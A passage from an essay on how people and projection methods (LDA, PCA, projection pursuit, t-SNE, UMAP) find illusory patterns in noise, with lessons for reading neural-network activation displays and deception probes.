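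They therefore used pictures of randomly scattered dots in a later experiment. Participants recalled a threatening event in which they either had or lacked control, then looked at ten of these pictures. On average, those who recalled lacking control saw images in 2.92 of the ten, compared with 0.92 for the others (p = 0.04). But the test involved only 25 people. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but argued that the consistent results across experiments made up for it.

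Later research casts doubt on the idea that threatening people's sense of control makes them see more illusory patterns. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other agents. They found no effect of threatening people's sense of control, and Bayesian analyses favoured the null hypothesis. Van Elk and Lodder also repeated an earlier meta-analysis and found a fairly small effect and strong evidence of publication bias. Studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so even the small effect is probably an overestimate.

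The matter isn't completely settled, because none of the replication attempts listed in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) directly repeated the experiment with random dots. According to the paper, most of them changed either the way of inducing a lack of control or the outcome. The one direct replication in the list also failed, but it tested a different claim, about belief in a controlling God.

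The other reason is that the recall task may change more than people's sense of control. Bukowski and colleagues analysed what people wrote and found that memories of having control and memories of lacking it also differed in other ways, including how emotional they were. An effect on pattern perception could therefore come from mood. In *Lacking Control*, a separate pair of experiments, people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns if the situation was negative but fewer images if it was positive.

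The random-dot result could be real, but a p-value of 0.04 from 25 people is weak evidence, and the broader effect looks small or absent. The baseline figures may be more useful than the disputed difference, because even people who had just recalled being in control saw images in about 9% of the random-dot pictures.

### False insights from charts

Participants in face experiments are told exactly what to look for. Someone exploring data with charts usually has to decide what counts as a pattern, which is closer to what a researcher does with an activation display.

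Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, had people explore synthetic data with a visualization tool and report what they found. Over 60% of the reported insights were false. Garg and Wang (2022) explain in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of course slides, how the researchers decided which insights were true. The data were about sleep or shopping, with 10 or 12 attributes such as age and hours of sleep. The researchers built in half as many correlated pairs as there were attributes, then checked each correlation a participant reported against the list of those pairs.

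Other insights were about averages, spreads, shapes or rankings. One participant wrote that people over 55 seemed to sleep less on average than younger people. To check claims like this, the researchers generated 100 million records from the same model and ran a statistical test, with a correction for the number of tests. A sample that large has almost no sampling noise, so a difference that appeared only in the participant's small dataset would usually disappear.

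The 60% figure is close to a false discovery proportion, because it is a share of the insights people reported. It does not mean that people see patterns in 60% of pattern-free charts. Garg and Wang give averages of 5.5 reported insights per participant and 22.1 further comparisons that participants made but did not report. If 60% of the 5.5 were false, participants reported an average of 3.3 false insights each. If none of the unreported comparisons contained a real pattern, there would be 25.4 pattern-free comparisons per participant (3.3 plus 22.1), and the false positive rate would be 3.3 out of 25.4, or 13%. The rate would be higher if some of the unreported comparisons contained real patterns, because the denominator would be smaller.

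Sources disagree about what the 60% measures. A few insights were claims that two things were unrelated, and these could be wrong too. Garg and Wang treat the 60% as the share of all insights that were wrong, and put the false discovery rate at nearly 75%. Another research team, whose experiment I describe below, calls the 60% itself the false discovery rate. On either reading, most of what people reported was wrong.

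Statistical tests removed most of the mistakes. According to Garg and Wang, testing the insights on the same data lowered the false discovery rate to 11%, and testing them on new data lowered it to 4.6%. Testing on the original data but correcting for every comparison a participant had made, including the unreported ones, gave 6%. The researchers used video, audio and eye-tracking recordings to work out what participants had looked at and rejected.

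People seem to do better when the questions are narrower. In a study by Battle and Heer, participants answered specific questions about data, such as which part of an aircraft gets damaged most often, and at most 25% of the answers were wrong. This error rate isn't directly comparable to a false discovery proportion. Battle and Heer suggest that their participants were also more skilled with data.

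### Incentives and uncertainty

Zgraggen and colleagues' participants had no particular reason to be cautious. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Odds and Insights* that people may report as many insights as they can if nobody tells them the consequences of reporting a false one. Their online experiment, with 180 participants, penalized mistakes.

Participants played a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable on average. They saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time, one per region, and each graph showed data from only 20 of the region's 200 stores. In about 70% of the regions, the average profit was not above zero. Participants earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly marking one. They earned 10 for correctly leaving a region unmarked and lost 40 for missing a profitable one. Those who did well enough got a cash bonus.

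In signal detection theory, these payoffs should move the criterion. If p is the probability that a region is profitable, marking it gains 50p − 150(1 − p) points on average, and leaving it unmarked gains 10(1 − p) − 40p. Marking is the better choice only if p is above 0.64. With equal rewards and penalties, the threshold would be 0.5.

Each participant saw either a plain scatterplot of the stores' profits, the average with a 50% confidence interval, or a curve showing how likely different values of the average were. Sarma and colleagues compared people's decisions with two statistical procedures. One tested each region at a 25% significance level without adjusting for the number of regions. The other, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, adjusted its threshold to keep the expected share of its discoveries that were false below 25%.

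People who saw the scatterplots made more false positives than the uncorrected test, while those who saw the intervals or curves made fewer than that test but more than Benjamini–Hochberg. Sarma and colleagues report false positives as a share of all the graphs, including those of profitable regions: 14–15% for the intervals and 10–13% for the curves. Dividing by 0.7 gives a rough false positive rate of 20–21% for the intervals and 15–19% for the curves.

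In every group, more than 25% of the discoveries were false, even though the payoffs were designed to discourage them. When the number of graphs rose from 12 to 20, the false positive rate stayed about the same, whereas a formal correction would have become stricter.

The experiment shows that displaying uncertainty helps, but everyone had the same incentives, so we can't tell how much those helped. Repeating the task with no penalty for false positives would help answer that.

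### From noise and charts to activation displays

The percentages in these experiments probably don't carry over to interpretability researchers, who can study a list of top-activating texts for hours rather than glimpsing a blurred image for a fifth of a second. The extra time might help them notice that a pattern is weak, but it also gives them more chances to find another one.

The effect of expectations seems more likely to carry over. People labelling a sparse autoencoder's latents usually expect most of them to have a meaning, and their task is to supply a label. If a lab measures its staff's false-alarm rate by showing them null displays and telling them that many contain nothing, the rate might be lower than when the same people examine a model they already suspect of deception. The measured rate would be more useful if the lab gave people the same background and instructions as in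 the real investigation.

Researchers also rarely find out which of their patterns were false. Someone who moves from a layer full of clear patterns to one with hardly any might therefore keep judging patterns the same way, as Cropper and colleagues' students did, and end up with mostly false reports.

Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to open-ended interpretability work, and Sarma and colleagues' scatterplots, like many activation displays, show raw data without indicating uncertainty. But neither experiment tested experts on neural networks, and it's hard to predict how expertise would change the results. An expert should be better at recognising a real pattern, which would raise d′. But the same knowledge makes it easier to think of an explanation for a random list, which people can do even for random sets of sentences. A background in statistics had no significant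 correlation with accuracy among Zgraggen and colleagues' participants, but most of them were novices. To find out whether experts are more accurate or just more willing to say "yes", someone would have to show them both null displays and displays with planted patterns.

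## What lineup experiments with human observers have found

Researchers measure the power of lineups by planting a pattern of known strength in simulated data and counting how many people find it among the null plots. If a conventional test exists for the same pattern, they can run it on the same data and compare its power with that of the lineup.

### People and conventional tests

Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, compared lineups with conventional regression tests, such as the t-test of whether a variable helps to predict an outcome. They simulated the data and recruited observers through Mechanical Turk. In the first of three experiments, observers looked for the panel with the biggest vertical difference between its two box plots. In the second, they looked for the scatterplot whose fitted line had the steepest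 slope. In the third, they looked for the steepest slope in contaminated data, which broke the assumptions of the conventional test.

Researchers compare lineups with statistical tests using power curves, which show how the chance of detecting a pattern rises with its strength. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, lineups had similar power to a t-test on clean data and did much better on contaminated data.

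The questions told people exactly what to look for. That made the comparison fair, but it did not test the main appeal of lineups, that observers can notice something nobody specified. Majumder and colleagues themselves saw little reason to use a lineup where a suitable conventional test exists.

People also did well in *Variations of Q-Q Plots*, where 674 observers looked for samples that did not come from a normal distribution. A Q-Q plot compares the sorted data with the values a normal distribution would give, so a normal sample lies close to a straight line. All 24 samples had more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. The lineups rejected normality for 12 of them, while Shapiro–Wilk, the best conventional test, rejected it for 8.

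The observers' advantage over conventional tests may come from how the null plots were made rather than from sharper eyes. The researchers made these plots using an estimate of spread based on the middle half of each sample, which outliers barely affect, while most of the conventional tests used an estimate that outliers inflate. When the researchers redrew one of the easy lineups using the second kind of estimate, they thought the real panel no longer stood out, but they did not test this on observers. In another case, the choice of null hypothesis had a large effect. All 33 observers picked the real data when the null plots came from a standard normal distribution, but only 3 of 27 did when the null plots had the same spread as the data.

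### Patterns that tests find and people miss

Li and colleagues found that people reading residual plots were less sensitive than conventional tests. A residual is the gap between an observed value and a model's prediction. If the model fits well, a plot of the residuals is a shapeless band. They planted either a curve or an uneven spread in the residuals, and collected 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups from 443 people, who could choose several panels, or none if they saw no difference. In the main comparison, 11 people evaluated each lineup.

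| Planted pattern | Observers reject | Conventional test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Too many extreme values (*Variations of Q-Q Plots*) | 50% | 33% (Shapiro–Wilk) |
| Curve (Li and colleagues) | 32% | 69% (RESET) |
| Uneven spread (Li and colleagues) | 56% | 76% (Breusch–Pagan) |

In Li and colleagues' experiment, observers rejected only one lineup that the matching conventional test did not, and the two p-values were close (0.026 for the lineup and 0.056 for the test). Making the conventional tests stricter did not reproduce the observers' decisions, so observers were not simply applying a stricter version of the same tests.

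Li and colleagues think the human threshold is often the more useful one. Every model is slightly wrong, and a departure too faint to see will often make no difference to later conclusions, but with enough data a test will flag it anyway. Cook (2015), in *Data Visualization*, describes how researchers used data on almost half a million flights to compare how efficiently Seattle airport ran under 36 wind directions. The best and worst directions differed significantly, but so did 31 of the other 34, which the researchers attributed to the size of the dataset rather than to differences anyone could use. Activation datasets can easily be larger.

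The problem with this argument is that an insensitive observer also misses real structure. Every lineup in the comparison contained a planted departure, so each one that observers failed to reject was a miss. Observers missed more than half of the curves that the RESET test detected. Li and colleagues did not measure whether those curves would have changed anyone's conclusions, and they acknowledge that further work is needed to determine how much departure is too much. Using more than 11 observers per lineup would probably have lowered the human threshold.

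Ignoring a faint curve is usually safe for a regression model, but ignoring a faint sign of deception in a network's activations would be harder to justify, because even a faint sign can matter a great deal.

A better argument for human observers is that they can detect many kinds of pattern. In Li and colleagues' experiment, conventional tests usually missed patterns they were not designed for unless the patterns were particularly strong. One exception was the Shapiro–Wilk test, which is designed to test for normality but detected uneven spread about as well as observers did. At its usual setting, even the RESET test, which looks for curves, often missed a curve with many bends. Observers also found that curve the hardest to detect, but using them didn't require choosing a setting. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, that visual tests do worse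 than conventional tests when the conventional tests' assumptions hold but better when those assumptions fail.

### Groups that only seem to separate

The closest statistical precedent for an activation scatterplot is *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2015), which re-examined a published claim that wasps with different social roles differed in gene activity. According to Cook's slides, the data came from 48 wasps in four groups of 12 (workers, queens, nest founders and potential queens), with measurements from 40 randomly selected gene probes. The plot used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the flat projection that best separates labelled groups.

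To make each null plot, the researchers shuffled the labels among the wasps and then refitted the projection. Refitting was essential because, under the original projection, the shuffled groups would have looked mixed and observers would have found the real panel. With refitting, the wasp data looked no different from data with random labels, because a projection fitted to so many measurements on so few wasps can separate almost any grouping. Amy Toth, who led the original wasp study, co-authored the re-examination.

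This means the plot was not evidence that gene activity differs among the four kinds of wasp, though it may still differ. The same problem is likely when a researcher uses a few hundred examples and thousands of units to fit a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers.

*Colour Blinded by the Noise* uses this kind of lineup to explain how observers can see a pattern even when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. They may see separated groups in all 20 panels and so be unable to pick out the real one. If they saw the real panel alone, most would probably report a pattern.

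Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested observers on simulated datasets with two groups of 15 points. Some datasets were pure noise, and others had a real gap in one dimension, six standard deviations wide, that would be obvious in a plot of that dimension alone. To choose how many dimensions to use, they added up the differences between the group averages across all dimensions. By their formulas, pure noise gives an average total of about 6 in 20 dimensions and 29 in 100. The real gap adds about 5.7 in both cases, but the standard deviation of the total grows from 1.0 to 2.2, so extra dimensions make real separation harder to distinguish from chance.

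*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) describes a similar check that needs no observers. A program finds the direction that best separates two groups, measures the separation along it, and repeats both steps many times with shuffled labels. In the paper's example, both groups are samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. If the only question is whether two groups differ, this test is easier to run than a lineup and can use thousands of null datasets instead of 19.

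In a lineup study of soybean gene data, observers overwhelmingly picked the real data, according to slides from VicBioStat (2016). The study is described in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014). Researchers had searched the dataset for the gene whose activity differed most between two genetic types. Because such a search always finds something, they randomized the experimental design for each null plot and repeated the whole search, so that each null panel also showed the most striking gene in its own dataset. The same method would suit a researcher who has picked the most striking neuron out of thousands.

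### Differences between observers

The 2014 paper by Majumder and colleagues covers ten experiments, with 2,321 participants and 1,911 lineups in total. Accuracy differed little between demographic groups. For a young American woman looking at a lineup of average difficulty, the estimated chance of a correct pick was 33.6% with a high-school education and 37.7% with a graduate degree. Age and country made a difference of about five percentage points at most, and gender had no significant effect.

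How well people did depended much more on the difficulty of the lineup than on who was looking at it. Majumder and colleagues estimated individual ability in three experiments. In two, people differed noticeably, though less than the lineups did. In the third, on separation between coloured groups, people's basic ability accounted for almost none of the variation in the fitted model. Individual skill may matter more for faint patterns. In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, participants differed most when the pattern was weak, and some did badly throughout.

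Participants in the same three experiments evaluated ten lineups each. With practice, they got faster in all three experiments, but their accuracy improved in only one, and only slightly. Ten lineups is very little training, so we can't predict from these results how well someone with years of experience reading activation displays would do.

Majumder and colleagues also found no significant effect of where the real panel appeared in the lineup. They had only 222 responses spread over 50 lineups, so a small effect is still possible.

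### Plot design and the wording of the question

Changes meant to improve a plot can make the real data harder to pick out. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* includes a design that turns the reference line horizontal, which should make it easier to judge how far points lie from the line. Lineups with this design rejected normality 24 times out of 48, compared with 29 for the standard design. In one case, 16 of 27 observers found the real data in the standard design, but only 1 of 21 did in the horizontal one, where 18 chose the same null panel. Shaded confidence bands seem to have misled them, because they looked for points outside the shading. The horizontal design made such points more prominent even when they weren't evidence against normality.

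The design of a plot can also bring people's judgments closer to the results of a statistical test. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* showed 137 people 125 images modelled on colour blindness tests, in which coloured dots may form a digit, using the colour schemes of five kinds of map. On a standard map, where each dot shows only an average value, the digit was equally easy to see however uncertain the averages were. Showing the uncertainty through colour saturation made no significant difference. But when each dot showed 50 random draws from its range of plausible values, the digit became harder to see as the uncertainty grew, roughly in line with conventional tests. A plot of average activations has the same weakness as the standard map, because it can look equally clear whether each average comes from ten examples or ten thousand.

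The false positive rate on images of pure noise was only about 3%, well below the rates in the face experiments. Participants could answer that they saw no number, which may have helped, though some wrote that they thought there was always one to find. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the 3% includes every number reported or only those that matched the digit assigned to the image. If only the matches count, people reported numbers more often than this.)

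The wording of the question can change which panel is the right answer. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018) includes a lineup of box plots for a red and a green group. Observers asked which panel has the largest vertical difference between the groups should pick panel 15, while those asked where green is furthest above red should pick panel 6.

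General questions can also cause problems, because observers may pick a panel for a feature other than the one being tested. Majumder and colleagues made a lineup that compared the 2012 US presidential election result with simulated results based on the polls. When asked which plot was most different, 12 of 72 people picked the real result (p = 0.0077). But only one panel, a null, showed the red tower taller than the blue, so an observer could reasonably have picked that one instead. Asking about the height difference would have avoided this.

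It may also matter whether people are asked to find a pattern or to approve one. In *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024), people were more accurate when they estimated the slope of a scatterplot themselves than when they judged whether a line already drawn on it was acceptable. If this carries over to activation displays, researchers should ask people to describe what they see before showing them a proposed label.

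### Predicting what people will pick

Knowing in advance how hard a lineup is would help researchers decide how many observers to recruit. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried to predict this from the distance between panels. Their simplest measure lays a grid over two plots, counts the points in each cell, and adds up the squared differences between the counts. They then calculate

δ = (average distance from the real panel to the null panels) − (largest such average for any null panel).

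A positive δ means the real panel is more unusual than every null panel. As δ increased, more people found the real panel, and they found it faster.

The measure has to match what people look at. The grid-based measure worked fairly well for box plots but failed badly for scatterplots with a fitted line, where people often found the real panel even though δ was negative. They were probably looking at the line, which the grid-based measure doesn't take into account. A measure based on the line's slope and height did much better, but it also failed in some cases. In one lineup, about 28% of people found the real panel even though δ was negative and a conventional test of the slope was not significant (p = 0.085).

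For separated groups, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried to predict people's choices from both the average and the smallest distance between groups. Both measures worked well overall, but in one lineup with 100 dimensions, the real panel should have been hard to find based on the average distance and easy to find based on the smallest. A single stray point can change the average considerably, so a researcher who relied on one measure could badly misjudge a lineup.

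### Machine observers

A distance measure is a very simple automated substitute for a human observer, and its errors differ from people's. A grid-based measure is unaffected by a fitted line or a shaded band, either of which can distract people or help them.

Li and colleagues expect a computer vision model to eventually replace paid observers of residual plots. Whether such a model made the same errors as people would probably depend on its training. For example, people seem to favour the left side of a plot. Li and colleagues' observers were slightly better at detecting a triangle of points facing one way than its mirror image, and observers of Q-Q plots said "left side different" more often than "right side different", even though the samples came from symmetric distributions. There is no obvious reason a model trained on simulated plots with known departures would learn this bias, and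 it might be more sensitive than people. A model trained on people's choices could learn both the bias and people's threshold for detecting departures.

Accuracy alone would not show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. To test that, researchers could give the model lineups that contain only null panels, like those Li and colleagues showed to people, and check whether it favours the same panels. They could run the same test on a general-purpose vision-language model, which answers questions about images, before using it to read activation displays. They would need new lineups and new human choices, because the model may have seen the published ones in training.

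## How projections create structure from random data

In the wasp study, a fitted projection could separate almost any grouping of 48 insects, even a random one. The problem can be worse in a neural network, where a layer may have thousands of units. A plot has only two axes, so somebody has to choose which two directions to show. If that choice depends on the data, the plot can show structure that exists only in the sample.

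### Two identical classes that look far apart

Suppose a researcher records activations from a layer of 4,096 units while a model gives 50 honest answers and 50 deceptive ones. They average the activation vectors in each class, subtract one average from the other, and score all 100 answers by projecting their vectors onto the resulting direction. Suppose also that the activations are unrelated to honesty, and that each unit's activation for every answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

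Call the number of units d and the number of answers in each class n.

1. A unit's average over n answers has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between its two class averages has a variance of 2/n. For n = 50 this is 0.04, which means that a typical unit differs by about 0.2 between the classes.
2. The squared length of the difference vector is the sum of d such squared differences, or about 2d/n. Here that is 4,096 × 0.04 = 164, so the length is about 12.8.
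3. Along this direction, the distance between the two class averages is exactly the length of the difference vector.
4. The answers in each class scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of about 1. Choosing the direction doesn't change this, because in Gaussian data the scatter around an average is independent of the average.

The classes therefore appear about √(2d/n) = 12.8 standard deviations apart. A plot with this direction as its horizontal axis would show two small, widely separated clumps, even though no single unit distinguishes the classes. Projecting onto this direction adds up 4,096 accidental differences, each with the sign that widens the gap.

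The gap disappears with fresh answers. Each original answer makes up 1/50 of its own class average, and this alone moves its score about 6.4 towards its own side. Fresh answers weren't used in either average, so their scores centre on zero for both classes. The average scores of two fresh groups of 50 would typically differ by only about 0.2. A researcher can run this check with little extra work by calculating the direction from half of the answers and plotting the other half.

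Collecting more data also helps, but slowly. With 5,000 answers in each class, the original answers would still appear 1.3 standard deviations apart.

### Correlated activations

Real units are correlated, which makes the false gap smaller. Let S be the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each unit and how each pair of units varies together. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total variance. The squared length of the difference vector is now about 2 × trace(S)/n. But accidental differences tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, and there the answers within each class are also more spread out. Their variance along the chosen direction is about trace(S²)/trace(S). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

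apparent separation ≈ √(2R/n), where R = (trace S)² / trace(S²).

R is called the participation ratio. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spread. It equals d if the activations vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary along a single line. Oskin trained small language models with 12 layers of width 768 and found participation ratios of about ten in the middle layers and seventy or more in the last.

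| Effective dimensions (R) | 50 per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (independent units) | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 70 (last layer in Oskin's models) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 (middle layers in Oskin's models) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a separation of 2 standard deviations, a line halfway between the classes would put about 84% of the answers on the correct side. That is much less dramatic than 12.8, but most people would probably still call it a pattern. (The formula gives typical values, and it gets rough when a few dimensions hold most of the variance.)

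The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If 50 deceptive answers come from slight rewordings of ten prompts, the effective n is closer to 10, and a participation ratio of 100 could then give a false gap of up to 4.5.

Other measures of effective dimensionality can't replace R. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the effective rank of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Effective rank is based on entropy, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that it gives more weight than the participation ratio to the many dimensions with little variance. For example, if one dimension out of 4,096 held 10% of the variance and the rest shared the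 remainder equally, the effective rank would be about 2,470 but the participation ratio only 98.

A low participation ratio doesn't protect against a false gap if the researcher uses a more flexible method. Linear discriminant analysis, the method behind the wasp plot, rescales the data so that dimensions with little variance count as much as the others. Even if the researcher knew S exactly, this rescaling would bring the false gap back to √(2d/n), or 12.8 standard deviations.

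### When a boundary can separate random labels

A probe that simply looks for any flat boundary between two classes can go further and separate them perfectly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often this is possible when the labels are random. Take N points in d dimensions, placed so that any d of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

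L(N, d) = 2 × Σ C(N − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

with C(N − 1, i) counting combinations, as in the lineup formula.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points under a given labeling can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly in either direction gives the new point either label, so one separable labeling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can take only one label. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

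The share of random labelings that are separable is L/2^N, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Every labeling is separable if there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half are if there are twice as many points as dimensions. In high dimensions, the share drops abruptly near this two-to-one ratio. With 1,000 units, a boundary can almost certainly separate 1,800 randomly labeled points, but the chance is about one in 100,000 for 2,200 points.

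The 100 answers in the example are far below the limit for 4,096 units. A probe could separate them perfectly by honesty, by whether the researcher recorded them in the morning, or by labels assigned by coin toss. This holds even if the units are correlated, as long as the points are linearly independent.

Cover also called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the old points put it on opposite sides. In high dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the number of old points reaches about 2d, and at 3d about half are. So we can infer very little about how a probe will classify new examples from perfect accuracy on its training examples. These results are for random labels, and Cover noted that they leave out the bunching of real categories, which makes prediction easier. The way to find out whether that bunching exists is to measure the probe's accuracy on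 new examples.

### Curves from random walks

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use labels, so it can't exaggerate the separation between labeled classes in this way. It finds perpendicular directions, called components, and ranks them by how much the points vary along each one. A plot usually shows the first two.

It can still produce a misleading shape when the points come in sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. They proved that if the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, the score on component k at step t out of T is proportional to

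(1/k) × cos(πkt/T).

Each component is therefore a smooth wave, even when the walk is jagged. The second wave has twice the frequency of the first, and since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

This happens because random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two positions is then nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks have almost the same table of distances, and the shape of a PCA plot depends only on that table.

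The share of a random walk's variance in component k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A two-dimensional plot therefore captures 76% of the variance even though the path is random, and people often take a high share as a sign that such a plot is a faithful summary.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training. They compared their theory with a linear model and with ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. The same shape could appear in activations if a researcher plots one vector per word through a long passage, or one per training checkpoint, and each vector differs from the last by a small change unrelated to the earlier changes. An arc might then look like a story with a beginning, a turning point and an end.

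Simulated random walks with steps of a similar size would be a better comparison than shuffling the order of the points. PCA ignores order, so shuffling would leave the points where they were and change only colours or connecting lines based on time. The real plot would stand out from the shuffled ones because neighbours in time are similar, which the researcher already knew.

### Searching for an interesting view

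Projection pursuit methods search for directions in which the data look interesting, for example because they form clumps instead of a bell curve. The researcher picks a score for interestingness, and a program looks for the direction that maximises it.

In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) asked what such a search could find in pure Gaussian noise as the number of dimensions p and the number of points n both grow.

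- If p grows much faster than n, some direction will approximate any distribution at all.
- If the ratio p/n settles at a fixed value, some distributions are out of reach, but various non-Gaussian ones can still appear, depending on the ratio.
- If n grows much faster than p, every direction gives a bell curve.

Algebra explains the first case. Finding a direction that gives 50 points a chosen set of scores means solving 50 linear equations. The direction has 4,096 adjustable weights, so there are far more unknowns than equations. A solution therefore exists whether the researcher wants two clumps, five clumps or a smooth slope, and changing the measure of interestingness doesn't prevent this.

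More data and a narrower search both help. A million activation vectors from a layer with 4,096 units come close to the third case, where it would be hard to find a clearly two-humped projection of Gaussian noise. Bickel and colleagues showed that in the middle case, directions that use only a few of the p variables all give bell curves in the limit, which favours looking at single neurons, despite their other problems. But this result applies to very large samples, and someone who screens thousands of neurons on 50 texts will still find a few odd ones. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, also study the middle case, for projections onto any fixed number of dimensions, so the problem extends to two-dimensional maps.

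### How t-SNE and UMAP make a map

PCA and projection pursuit give each point a score on a fixed direction. t-SNE and UMAP instead move the points around on a flat map until near neighbours in the original space are also near neighbours on the map.

1. For each point, turn the distances to all other points into probabilities of being its neighbour. The probabilities follow a bell curve centred on the point and add up to 1.
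2. Adjust the width of each bell curve so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The researcher sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. Combine the two probabilities for each pair, since A may count B as a close neighbour when B has many closer ones.
4. Give every point a starting position on the map and calculate similar probabilities there, using a curve with heavier tails than the bell curve.
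5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, and stop when no small move helps.

The mismatch for a pair is P × log(P/Q), where P is the probability in the original space and Q is the probability on the map. Pairs with a large P dominate the total, so t-SNE gives priority to keeping close neighbours together. The heavier tails in step 4 leave room for distinct blobs, and changing the tails can change the number of blobs. *Tree-SNE* (Robinson and Pierce-Hoffman, 2020) describes maps of handwritten digits that have one blob per digit at the standard setting but split further into handwriting styles when the tails are heavier. Both maps are reasonable, and neither shows how many groups there really are.

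UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the points on a map, pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart. Every point gets its full set of neighbours, even if they are all far away or barely closer than the other points, so UMAP builds a neighbour network from random noise too.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, treat both methods as these two phases, and suggest examining the links before looking at the map. For each point, they calculate how much of its link strength goes to points with the same label. If the expected groups are missing from the links, the placement phase can't recover them. If they are present in the links but not on the map, the placement is at fault.

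### Clusters that t-SNE exaggerates

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show compact, well-separated clusters if the data contain them. Researchers looking at a t-SNE map need the converse, that clusters on the map mean clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) later showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a map can't reveal how strong the clusters in the data are.

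They measure cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, and 0 means minimal separation. They prove that for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, another dataset with the same number of points can have any chosen fraction of the original's silhouette score, however small. t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for both datasets at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

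The proof relies on a property of step 1. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks each term in the neighbour probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 2 apart between them, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. They now differ by only about 1.5%, but the map is the same.

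Bergam and colleagues call the weaker dataset an impostor. They built one for a well-known set of gene measurements from 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the real data's map. The two datasets also looked similar in UMAP, though some clusters were in different positions.

The impostor dataset keeps the order of the distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours. In this sense its clusters are faint rather than invented. t-SNE ignores any amount added equally to every squared distance. This can be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one, and t-SNE filters it out. But when all the distances are nearly equal, tiny chance differences between them determine the map. Bergam and colleagues made several datasets of 200 points whose squared distances were all within about 1% of one another, and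 got very different maps. They chose these datasets deliberately, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Clusters can also vanish. Another experiment used 400 points drawn from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. Adding a single point at the average of all the others made the two clusters disappear from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In high dimensions, points are typically farther from one another than from their average. For standard Gaussian data in 2,000 dimensions, two points are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up much of their neighbour probability. UMAP reacted less to one such point, though several could change the shape of its clusters.

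A careful researcher could add this kind of point by accident, for example by including the average activation in the dataset as a landmark before running t-SNE.

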